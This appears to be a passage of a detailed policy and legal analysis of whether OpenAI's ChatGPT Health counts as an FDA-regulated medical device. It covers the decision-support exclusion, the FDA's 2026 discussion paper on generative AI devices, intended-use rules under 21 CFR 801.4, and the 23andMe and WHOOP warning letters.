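The FDA writes in its January guidance that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood glucose and planned activity. At the March meeting, someone asked about software in an ultrasound device that patients operate themselves under medical oversight. Deoras answered that the software would not qualify for the exclusion if its maker intended it to give recommendations to the patient.

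The FDA also writes that it "supports increased access" to decision support for patients, and that its policies on wellness products and mobile apps still apply. So the agency considers this software a device but is willing to leave some of it unregulated.

The January revision also relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, a function that gave a professional one specific answer instead of a list of options fell outside the exclusion. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against such a function if only one option is clinically appropriate. But the function must still meet all the other requirements, including that it be intended for professionals, so the change does not cover ChatGPT Health.

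In an FDA example close to Fidji Simo's antibiotic story, software may recommend a specific antibiotic to a professional based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospitalizations and earlier antibiotics. The FDA also excludes software that warns professionals when a patient's existing disease makes a drug unsafe. The warning Simo received could have qualified for that exclusion if the resident had asked the software about her history. It could not qualify because Simo asked ChatGPT herself, even though she then showed the resident the answer.

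This distinction exists because a physician can recognize a bad recommendation and a patient often can't, though it may look backwards to anyone who wants to give patients more control. That reason is weaker when the patient takes the answer to a physician before acting on it, as in Simo's case, but ChatGPT Health doesn't require users to do that.

### Models that gave device-like advice

In March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter published "Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output" in the journal npj Digital Medicine. They tested whether answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 would stay within the limits for software that is not a medical device. Weissman described the study in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

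The researchers wrote prompts in which a clinician described a patient, asked for advice, and asked again as the situation developed. They also gave the models one or several examples of answers that would not make a model a device under the FDA's guidance. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and calculated the proportion of answers that met their criteria.

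Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, most often in emergencies. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires a trained clinician.

These models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions much better, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with 2026 models and published the results. The FDA also revised its standard in January. Software that gives a single recommendation no longer necessarily faces enforcement, but urgency still counts against software because it leaves a professional no time to review the advice.

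The study has little bearing on whether ChatGPT Health qualifies for the exclusion, because its prompts came from simulated clinicians, and the exclusion is unavailable when the user is a patient, however the model words its answer. The result matters more for Martin and Peile's premise about barriers. If examples in a prompt did not keep a model within bounds, a sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to do so either. But OpenAI could also use the result in its defense. If makers did not know how to build a reliable barrier without making the product useless, the lack of one is poor evidence that they wanted people to use the product for diagnosis. Weissman suggested developing better ways to constrain output, as developers already do to stop models from infringing copyright or giving out dangerous information.

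### Failing the exclusion does not make a product a device

The main objection to the argument from the Cures Act is that software which fails the exclusion isn't automatically a device. A crossword app fails it too, because it makes no recommendations to health professionals, but the FDA has no authority to regulate it. Under the statute, a function that fails the exclusion is subject to device regulation only if it "otherwise meets the definition of a device", which means its maker must intend it for diagnosis, treatment or another of the listed purposes.

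The FDA's statement about patients and caregivers seems to skip that step, probably because the agency was writing about recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. If a maker *intends* its software to give such recommendations, the software has one of the listed purposes almost by definition. OpenAI would say that it doesn't intend this, and that ChatGPT Health explains information and leaves the decisions to users and their doctors.

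That answer is hard to reconcile with some of the FDA's examples of decision support. In one, software reads blood glucose results and a diagnosis of prediabetes from a patient's record, then suggests next steps such as more frequent appointments or seeing a specialist. It is not a device when it gives that list to a professional and meets the other criteria. If ChatGPT gives much the same list to the patient, the content is still decision support, but the exclusion no longer applies. OpenAI promotes the product for understanding test results and preparing for appointments, so it would have to argue that explaining a result and suggesting what to do next is not one of the product's purposes.

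The exclusion may also be evidence that the definition covers decision support, since Congress would have had little reason to exclude decision support for professionals if the definition had never covered it. On that reading, similar software for patients was a device before 2016 and still is. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress called the provision "Clarifying Medical Software Regulation" and may have wanted to remove doubt about software that was never a device.

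Some people have long thought that ChatGPT's general purpose keeps it outside the FDA's authority. An early Bloomberg Law article, *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*, quotes a commentator named Atkins, who did not expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT itself but could imagine oversight of a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT Health falls between these two cases because OpenAI made it specifically for health but offers it to the public and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

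UpDoc, a program for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes, is a clearer case. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes it as the first FDA-cleared software with a language model that patients use directly. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the FDA's database shows that the agency cleared UpDoc V1.0 as a prescription device on 23 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service therefore seems to have missed this clearance in June, when it found no sign of an authorized device built on generative AI. UpDoc's maker sought clearance for a stated medical purpose, but OpenAI has stated no such purpose for ChatGPT Health, so the FDA would have to establish one from how the company designed and promoted the product.

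## The case for new device rules written for generative AI

UpDoc got through the FDA's ordinary process because it does one thing, under a doctor's instructions, whereas ChatGPT Health does many things for anyone who asks. Some people conclude that generative AI needs its own device rules, whichever side is right about the current definition of a device. The American College of Radiology wants the FDA to update its routes to market, and OpenAI has asked for a clear route for consumer products. The FDA set out the most detailed version of the idea in an August 2026 discussion paper. It has not adopted any of it so far, and the paper doesn't settle which chatbots are devices.

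### Why the existing categories fit badly

Device review works best when a product takes a known kind of input and gives a predictable output. The maker of a program that looks for tumors in chest scans can run it on a few thousand scans and count its mistakes. A chatbot's maker can't do the equivalent, because users can ask anything and similar questions can get different answers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August paper, adds that one generative product may perform several tasks. It may also change after release, whenever someone updates the underlying model, prompts, guardrails or retrieval method.

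The law starts from a product's intended use, which is awkward when one product has many purposes. The FDA thinks open-ended products make that use harder to confine, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, drawing on Data & Society's research into how people use chatbots for emotional support. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a week of dinner ideas may mention that most meals now make them ill, and the conversation becomes medical even though they did not choose a medical product.

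Frequent changes are a problem too, because a significant change to a cleared device generally needs another submission. A company that revises its product as often as OpenAI has revised ChatGPT Health would have to file often or slow down. Slowing down might be safer for patients, but it could also delay corrections to dangerous advice.

Not everyone thinks these difficulties call for new rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby group, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology did not. AdvaMed's members have a reason to prefer the existing routes, since they already know how to use them.

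### What the FDA has authorized

In September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI through the existing routes, though it had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component.

That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc, whose maker says it uses large language models that talk to patients. Innolitics traced the claim to 2024 press coverage that named OpenAI's GPT-4 among the models. But the FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 as a drug-dose calculator substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, without any clinical testing. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions conversation by voice and text but not generative AI.

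UpDoc's design explains how it could fit an old category. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the maximum dose, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by talking or typing, and a fixed calculation produces the next dose. UpDoc does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, likewise describes a language model that handles the conversation while a locked algorithm handles the dosing.

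According to the law firm Katten, the FDA defines a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. If the agency sees UpDoc's conversation as only a way to enter data, it could leave the product out of its count. This is an inference, since Davis Jamison's published remarks don't mention UpDoc. If it is right, the Congressional Research Service may have been counting the same way in June rather than overlooking UpDoc. The FDA's public list does little to settle the question. According to *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, an article by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the agency has only promised to explore ways of tagging devices that contain such models.

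McGuireWoods believes the clearance proves there is a viable route for products in which patients talk to a language model. But the route is narrow, because the model in UpDoc makes no medical decisions. ChatGPT Health doesn't follow a clinician's plan, and it can discuss an unexpected symptom that a user mentions instead of locking.

Besides RecovryAI's app for patients, MedTech Dive lists three generative products with breakthrough designations. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners each have a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts radiology reports, and Modella AI has a tool that analyzes pathology images and clinical data. The FDA has also admitted generative products to TEMPO, a pilot program in which companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

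Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." She said many companies stick to administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Her account supports the complaint that the rules are unclear, but not necessarily the stronger claim that they are unsuitable.

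### Two committee meetings and a discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024, on medical devices that use generative AI. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that members disagreed about whether the FDA, manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for these devices. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine.

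In November 2025 the committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would give therapy to a patient with major depressive disorder, according to RAPS. An article on the legal site Mondaq says the FDA emphasized the difference between products that a clinician supervises and products that diagnose or treat patients on their own. The consumer group Public Citizen testified that generative therapy bots may never be appropriate for children, even if they prove safe and effective in adults.

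The maker of a prescription chatbot would have submitted it for FDA review, but many people use chatbots whose makers have not done so. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used one for mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. In the 30-page paper, the agency asks 26 questions. It states on its page for the paper that the document is not draft or final guidance and does not propose any change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas fit its existing legal authority.

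### The risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid that would rate each generative function on two axes. One axis describes what the function does, and Crowell & Moring list four positions on it:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event;
- action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- action under the supervision of a health professional;
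- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

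The FDA would treat directiveness as a matter of degree. An answer could be directive without the words "should" or "recommend" if it were specific and personal enough, and adding "talk to your doctor" might not make it any less directive. The agency would also assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat can drift from information into instructions. It might rate functions for patients as riskier, since patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. It would count both missing an emergency and sending people to hospital unnecessarily as triage errors.

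All this gives a company's own description of its product less weight than the wellness policy that the FDA had revised in January.

### ChatGPT Health on the grid

The FDA has not placed ChatGPT Health on the grid. The placements in this table are the author's own illustration and assume, for the sake of argument, that each function is a device.

| What ChatGPT does | Activity | Harm if the answer is wrong |
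|---|---|---|
| Explains what a cholesterol test measures | Non-directive information | Limited |
| Suggests a brisk walk after dinner | Action-directing information | Limited for most people |
| Explains a hemoglobin A1c of 6.8% and advises seeing a doctor | Action-directing information | Moderate, because false reassurance could delay treatment for diabetes |
| Warns that a prescribed antibiotic may reactivate an old infection | Action-directing information | Severe |
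| Tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Action-directing information | Severe |
| Emails a training plan to a running partner | Action, with the user's permission | Limited |

The uses OpenAI named in January, such as understanding a test result or preparing for an appointment, mostly fall in the lower half of the grid. But the stories it tells to show the product's value, about Fidji Simo's antibiotic and the stroke warning for Ayrin Santoso's mother, belong near the severe end because a wrong answer in either case could have killed someone. OpenAI could not choose the low ratings for the whole product, since the FDA would look at what people would realistically discuss with it.

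The last row doesn't fit ChatGPT well, because the FDA's categories for software that acts distinguish supervision by a health professional from full autonomy, while ChatGPT asks the user for permission. This mismatch matters little for a training plan, but it would matter much more if one of OpenAI's always-on agents offered to cancel a follow-up appointment because a test result looked normal.

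The proactive updates are also hard to classify. A message that someone's resting heart rate has risen for three weeks contains no advice, so it looks non-directive. But Crowell & Moring note that the FDA is considering higher ratings for measurement and signal-processing functions, because users often can't verify the basis for the output. If the trend came from a faulty sensor or a miscalculation, the user would probably not know.

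In its comment to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that provides information for a future appointment carries much less risk than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. That comparison is sound when the appointment happens, but ChatGPT can't ensure that it does, and a reassuring answer may lead someone to cancel.

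### Testing software like a clinician

The FDA is considering an approach to software with open-ended inputs that resembles how physicians are assessed. Physicians can't be tested on every patient they might meet, so they take exams and then practice under supervision. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as users receive it, not the underlying model alone.

The exam part, which the FDA calls benchmarking, has ten possible elements. Innolitics's list includes clinical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions, consistency when someone rephrases a question, and performance across dialects and levels of literacy. One element covers how soon the software recognizes an emergency and whether it offers unwarranted reassurance to a user who wants it. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile's patient with a lingering cough would be a natural test case.

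Another element tests whether software stays within its stated scope during a long conversation or under pressure from a user. A company that says its product is not for diagnosis would have to show that the product does not diagnose when a user pushes it to. The product couldn't pass by refusing everything, because the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure.

A maker would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. It might run the software on past patients' questions, or run it alongside real care while hiding the output from those providing it. Trained actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge the software's answers in real cases. Only some products would need a prospective study.

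The FDA wants the people who grade the tests to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and would apply the same standard to a language model used as a grader. OpenAI's HealthBench scores would therefore probably not be enough by themselves, since OpenAI made the product, the model and the test.

A test of general abilities would address OpenAI's complaint about having to supply data for each disease, because examiners could test a sample of diseases instead of all of them. But OpenAI accepts review only for higher-risk systems intended for diagnosis or treatment. If the maker's stated intention decides which systems those are, ChatGPT Health would be exempt from the test.

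The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The objection is reasonable, because a chatbot that passes a broad exam may still fail at a task where mistakes are dangerous. But task-specific tests would leave gaps for ChatGPT Health, because someone has to choose the tasks and users will bring others.

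In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on FDA Law Blog, device specialist Lenz (2026) sees less novelty in the proposal. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and thinks the more basic question is how a maker should specify what a generative product has to achieve. Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The comparison with doctors is open to that objection because the FDA doesn't regulate medical practice, as some members of the 2024 panel had already pointed out.

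### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if its maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the original tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work, though someone would have to evaluate them too.

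Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model, costs money before the product earns any, and misses failures that appear only in use. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions and has lobbied for this change since 2024. The obvious objection is that monitoring finds errors only after they have affected patients. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. The agency may also need new legal powers to require the monitoring, according to Lenz.

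That objection is weaker for ChatGPT Health than for a new device. People already use the product and the FDA has no evidence before it, so monitoring would add oversight without replacing any. OpenAI could probably monitor on a larger scale than any hospital could. But a review by independent clinicians would involve strangers reading people's health conversations, and OpenAI would need a lawful and acceptable way to arrange that.

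For devices built on another company's model, the FDA suggests voluntary "master files". The model's developer would confidentially tell the FDA about the model's training data, known failures, safeguards and planned updates, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to a gel capsule manufacturer that tells the FDA its recipe without telling the drug company. A file would not authorize the model for any medical use. OpenAI wouldn't need one for ChatGPT Health, since it makes both the model and the product, but smaller companies that build on its models might. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

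### What the FDA left open

The FDA's discussion paper applies only to functions that are already devices, and it doesn't explain which generative functions those are. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a "threshold issue" for many developers. The agency acknowledges that some or all of the generative functions now used in health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight. OpenAI can therefore agree with the whole paper and still maintain that it doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health.

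Covington's lawyers also point out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. They see no sign that the FDA wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit within existing processes. The FDA may therefore have in mind only new methods under existing law, which is less than some advocates of new rules want.

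Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy case by case. In 2020 it accepted the first manufacturers' plans for future changes to their devices, before Congress had expressly authorized such plans. This approach does little to settle the status of a product whose maker doesn't apply for authorization.

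The FDA said it was not changing its policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies to reconsider any conclusion that a generative tool falls outside the agency's authority, particularly if the tool gives patients health information "even if framed as educational". This is cautious advice to clients about where the agency may be heading.

### The comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

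The Chamber of Commerce supports the grid in principle. It wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before rating its risk, and to publish worked examples so that companies and reviewers rate similar products alike. It also fears that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. But the Chamber agrees that adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells the user what to do does not make the answer less directive. This is a notable concession from a business group because OpenAI relies on similar wording when it says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and doesn't replace it.

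Provider groups want technology companies to be held responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for risk-based oversight. The providers' argument is even stronger for a consumer chatbot, where no doctor stands between the product and the patient. OpenAI's terms, however, leave much of the responsibility with users.

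People outside the industry worry most about consumer chatbots. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September that they were one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A test based on how people use a product would be easier to explain to patients than the present one. But the FDA's authority depends on intended use. To regulate a chatbot that nobody markets for health, the agency would have to show a medical purpose in some other way, or Congress would have to change the legal definition of a device.

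## Whether a disclaimer settles what a product is intended for

To regulate a chatbot whose maker denies any medical purpose, the FDA would have to show that purpose from other evidence. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, covers which evidence counts. Lawyers disagree mainly about what follows when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it has disclaimed.

### What counts as evidence of intention

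Under the current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a product's intended uses depend on the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". The word "objective" means that the FDA or a court infers the intention from evidence and need not accept the company's account of it. The evidence can come from:

- the company's "expressions", such as labels, advertising and statements by its representatives;
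- "the design or composition of the article";
- "the circumstances surrounding the distribution of the article".

Intent may also be shown, for example, when a company knows that people use its product "for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". The regulation formally interprets "intended uses" for a few other rules, mostly on labeling, but the FDA also applies that interpretation when deciding whether something is a device.

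The disclaimer and Fidji Simo's essay about the antibiotic are both expressions of OpenAI's. A government lawyer could quote the essay as evidence that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for decisions about treatment. OpenAI could answer that the resident still made the decision. The company's statements therefore support different conclusions about intended use, even before anyone considers the product's design.

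### Two readings of a company's knowledge

In its 2023 article *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, the law firm Mintz reads the regulation as generally exempting "simple knowledge" of an unapproved medical use, so it thinks the company must also promote that use for it to count as intended. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile take the opposite view in their essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, counting "knowledge of actual use by customers" among the sources from which the FDA may infer intention.

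The choice between these readings could decide the case for a general chatbot that nobody markets for health, but it matters less for ChatGPT Health. Mintz's lawyers were writing about chatbots in search engines, and they presumed that developers had not trained them specifically to answer medical questions well. OpenAI has since trained its models to do that, with physicians' help.

Mintz also thought the FDA would regulate an algorithm specifically trained on medical material to interpret "patient-specific data". ChatGPT Health interprets users' laboratory results. OpenAI could say that it didn't train the model specifically for this, since the same model writes poems and computer code, but a lawyer who accepted all of Mintz's analysis could still conclude that part of ChatGPT Health is a device.

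### The limit on knowledge added in 2021

Mintz's reading relies on an amendment that took effect on 1 September 2021. The regulation used to end with a sentence requiring manufacturers to supply adequate labeling for any use they knew people made of their product, even if they hadn't offered it for that use. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved product for a use the FDA hasn't reviewed, and manufacturers feared that merely knowing about this would put them in breach. *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), the FDA's proposal for the amendment, explains that they argued the new labeling would itself need approval, so they couldn't lawfully sell the product until the FDA approved the labeling.

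The FDA deleted the sentence and added that it would not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use a device in that way. This limit applies only to a device already "approved, cleared, granted marketing authorization, or exempted from premarket notification". It does not cover ChatGPT Health, because the FDA has not authorized the product for anything and the people using it are consumers, not health care providers.

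The FDA confirmed the point about authorization in a footnote to its final rule (Federal Register, 2021). Its position on a firm's knowledge of how its product is used does not extend to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". OpenAI could try to argue that ChatGPT Health is a low-risk device exempt from notification, but it would then be conceding that the product is a device, and its users would still be consumers.

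Mintz's lawyers were therefore wrong to extend the limit to chatbots. The FDA also rejects their view that promotion is necessary. When a commenter asked it to consider only activities that are promotional at their core, the agency replied that "direct promotion of the use is not necessary to establish intended use". In the 2020 proposal, the FDA listed the "known use" of a product with no approved medical use as relevant evidence, and gave the example of herbal products that people use for pain. Another of its examples is a device with diagnostic software "when the purported use does not include diagnosis". This resembles the dispute over ChatGPT Health, except that in the FDA's example, the product is already a device.

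This gives Martin and Peile only limited support. The FDA described its examples as evidence that may be relevant, not as proof, and said it would look at the circumstances of each case. If a maker's knowledge of medical use were always enough to make a product a medical device, a spreadsheet program would become one once its maker learned that people log their blood pressure in it. A court could also read the regulation more narrowly than the FDA does.

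### Design, locks and safety warnings

The 2021 amendment also added the words "design or composition". Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) quotes the FDA's explanation that product characteristics can help show that something is a device. The FDA said this had long been its policy.

Some commenters feared that the wording would discourage companies from designing products with several uses. The agency disagreed and gave a software example in which it may leave a locked function out of its review of a device, but the maker must get any necessary permission before unlocking it. OpenAI has not described any such lock on diagnosis in ChatGPT Health, which gives some support to Martin and Peile's argument about missing barriers. However, switching off a separate feature is far easier than stopping a chatbot from giving one kind of answer.

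According to the same Federal Register notice, if a drug company gives doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use to reduce the risk to patients who receive the drug anyway, the FDA would not treat those warnings as evidence that the company intends the use. OpenAI could argue by analogy that training ChatGPT to recognize emergencies is also a precaution.

### Courts and misleading labels

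Courts have long refused to treat a product's label as conclusive evidence of its intended use. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that products labeled as "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the sellers intended them as substitutes for cocaine and "[s]elf-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". In a 2016 case, sellers of synthetic marijuana were convicted of selling misbranded drugs. They had labeled it "not for human consumption" while knowing that customers bought it to consume.

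OpenAI's situation is different because nobody suggests that it is using "not intended for diagnosis" as a code its customers understand. A 1992 case about surgeons' gloves is a better comparison. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend the gloves for medical procedures, but the court held that merely saying so was not enough. It found that the gloves were devices, partly because the only customer, the U.S. government, bought them solely for medical use. The comparison is imperfect because people use ChatGPT for almost everything.

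The FDA accepts that a maker's claims can matter more for some products than for others. Honey has no therapeutic effect, so in a 1963 case it counted as a drug only because its seller claimed it was a panacea. An accurate answer about someone's blood results, by contrast, can serve as a diagnosis even if the label makes no claim. This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that text on a screen is like honey because it does nothing to the body.

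The Supreme Court has not decided whether intended use requires a claim. In a tobacco case in 2000, four dissenting justices pointed out that Congress had written "intended", not "claimed", but the majority left the issue open. The FDA also relies on a House report from 1976, the year Congress rewrote the law on devices. The report expressly allowed the government to consider how people use a product.

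### The 23andMe letter

The FDA's *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013) is a warning letter to a company that sold genetic tests directly to consumers. Customers sent in saliva and received a report on their genes. The FDA found that the service was a device and ordered the company to stop marketing it immediately.

The FDA relied mostly on 23andMe's own words. The company's website advertised "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" and called the service a "first step in prevention". The agency was also concerned about what customers might do with a wrong result. A false alarm about a gene linked to breast cancer could lead to unnecessary surgery, and an error about the blood thinner warfarin could lead someone to change the dose without consulting a doctor.

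23andMe had applied for clearance of several uses in 2012 but had not supplied the information the FDA asked for. The FDA said it had held more than 14 meetings and calls with the company and exchanged hundreds of emails, but heard nothing from it after May 2013, even as the company started advertising on television. Three days after the letter, 23andMe (2013) conceded that it had not met the FDA's expectations on timing and communication. The company says it later obtained FDA permission for several genetic health reports.

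The FDA's letter to 23andMe is weak authority for looking past a disclaimer, because it doesn't mention one. 23andMe named diseases in its marketing and had already treated its service as a device by applying for clearance. It also produced new medical data, while ChatGPT Health explains existing laboratory data. The FDA's concern about customers managing their own treatment still applies to ChatGPT Health, since a chatbot can discuss a change of dose in much more detail than a printed report can.

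### The WHOOP letter and what followed

The FDA's dispute with WHOOP was about a disclaimer. WHOOP's wristband has a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which the user calibrates once with an ordinary cuff. The feature then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In May and June 2025, WHOOP told the FDA that the feature was not intended for diagnosis and fell under the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software.

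The FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), the warning letter of 14 July, rejects both arguments. The agency cited 21 CFR 801.4 and reasoned that the feature's output, a blood pressure reading, is associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It had also cleared other monitors whose labels didn't mention diagnosis either. WHOOP displayed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range, and the FDA found the disclaimers "insufficient to outweigh" this design.

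The FDA then cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which in its view showed that the disclaimers did not work. These people were consumers, and the FDA had not authorized the feature for any use. The agency therefore did what Martin and Peile think it may do, though it used the evidence to support a case based mainly on design. It also worried that someone with hypertension who gets a falsely low reading at home may dismiss a high one at the doctor's office as nerves.

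*Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called this an aggressive approach to a wellness product and noted that less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a congressional committee he would like all Americans to use wearables.

WHOOP kept the feature running. In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness policy to allow some blood pressure estimates, and in June it closed the case. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reprints the FDA's letter. The agency wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the feature "as modified", because of changes to the product and its labeling and in line with the new policy. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, also reported that WHOOP's changes had satisfied the agency. The FDA's letter does not describe the changes, and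 its decision covers only this feature.

The FDA used enforcement discretion and did not say that it had misjudged the original feature or that a disclaimer should have been enough, so its legal reasoning from 2025 still stands. But the outcome shows that a company can keep a feature on the market after a warning letter while it argues its case, then change the product and its labeling, and avoid having to seek authorization.

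That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot. WHOOP's feature gave one kind of output, which the FDA could compare with monitors it had already cleared. ChatGPT Health has no standard output, so the agency would have to decide which answers represent the product. But ChatGPT can tell users which disease their results suggest, while WHOOP showed only numbers and colors.

### One user, three questions

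Suppose a user has connected blood results to ChatGPT, and they show that hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has fallen from 13 to 8 grams per deciliter in six months. The user asks for a summary to take to an appointment on Thursday, then asks "What is wrong with me?", then mentions being out of breath and asks whether to go to hospital. Since the July redesign, all of this can happen in an ordinary chat, under the same disclaimer.

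The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* has seven steps for developers to apply to each function. Developers first ask whether the function has a medical purpose, then check the exclusions, and finally consult the policy on mobile medical apps, under which the agency does not enforce its requirements for some devices. The table applies these steps and the types of evidence described in 21 CFR 801.4 to the three requests. The results are the author's illustration, not FDA findings.

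| Test | Summary for Thursday | "What is wrong with me?" | "Should I go to hospital?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's claims | It promotes this use | It disclaims diagnosis | It tells people with urgent symptoms to seek immediate professional help |
| Design | ChatGPT reads the connected results | ChatGPT can interpret results and symptoms together | OpenAI trained ChatGPT to judge urgency |
| Administration, lifestyle and patient records | No fit, except perhaps patient records | No fit | No fit |
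| Data display | Fits a plain list of results | No fit | No fit |
| Decision support | Not available, because the user is a patient | Not available | Not available |
| Mobile app policy | Probably not needed | Possible, by analogy with symptom checklists | Possible, by analogy with questionnaires that recommend a facility |
| Likely result | Not a device | A device, if OpenAI intends this use | A device, if OpenAI intends this use, but one the FDA might leave alone |

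The summary is the easiest case, but one sentence can add a second function to it. ChatGPT displays data when it lists the results by date. If it puts hemoglobin first and writes that the drop in its level needs an explanation, it also analyzes data, which the FDA counts as a separate function.

When a user asks what is wrong, ChatGPT might answer that their blood test results suggest anemia, possibly from internal bleeding. A doctor who said this would be making a provisional diagnosis. The legal result depends almost entirely on the Navigator's first step, where the developer decides for itself whether the function is "intended for a medical purpose". If OpenAI answers no, it is likely to conclude that the function is not a device. If it answers yes, no exclusion applies, and its best hope is the FDA's leniency toward symptom checklists, though these don't normally interpret blood tests.

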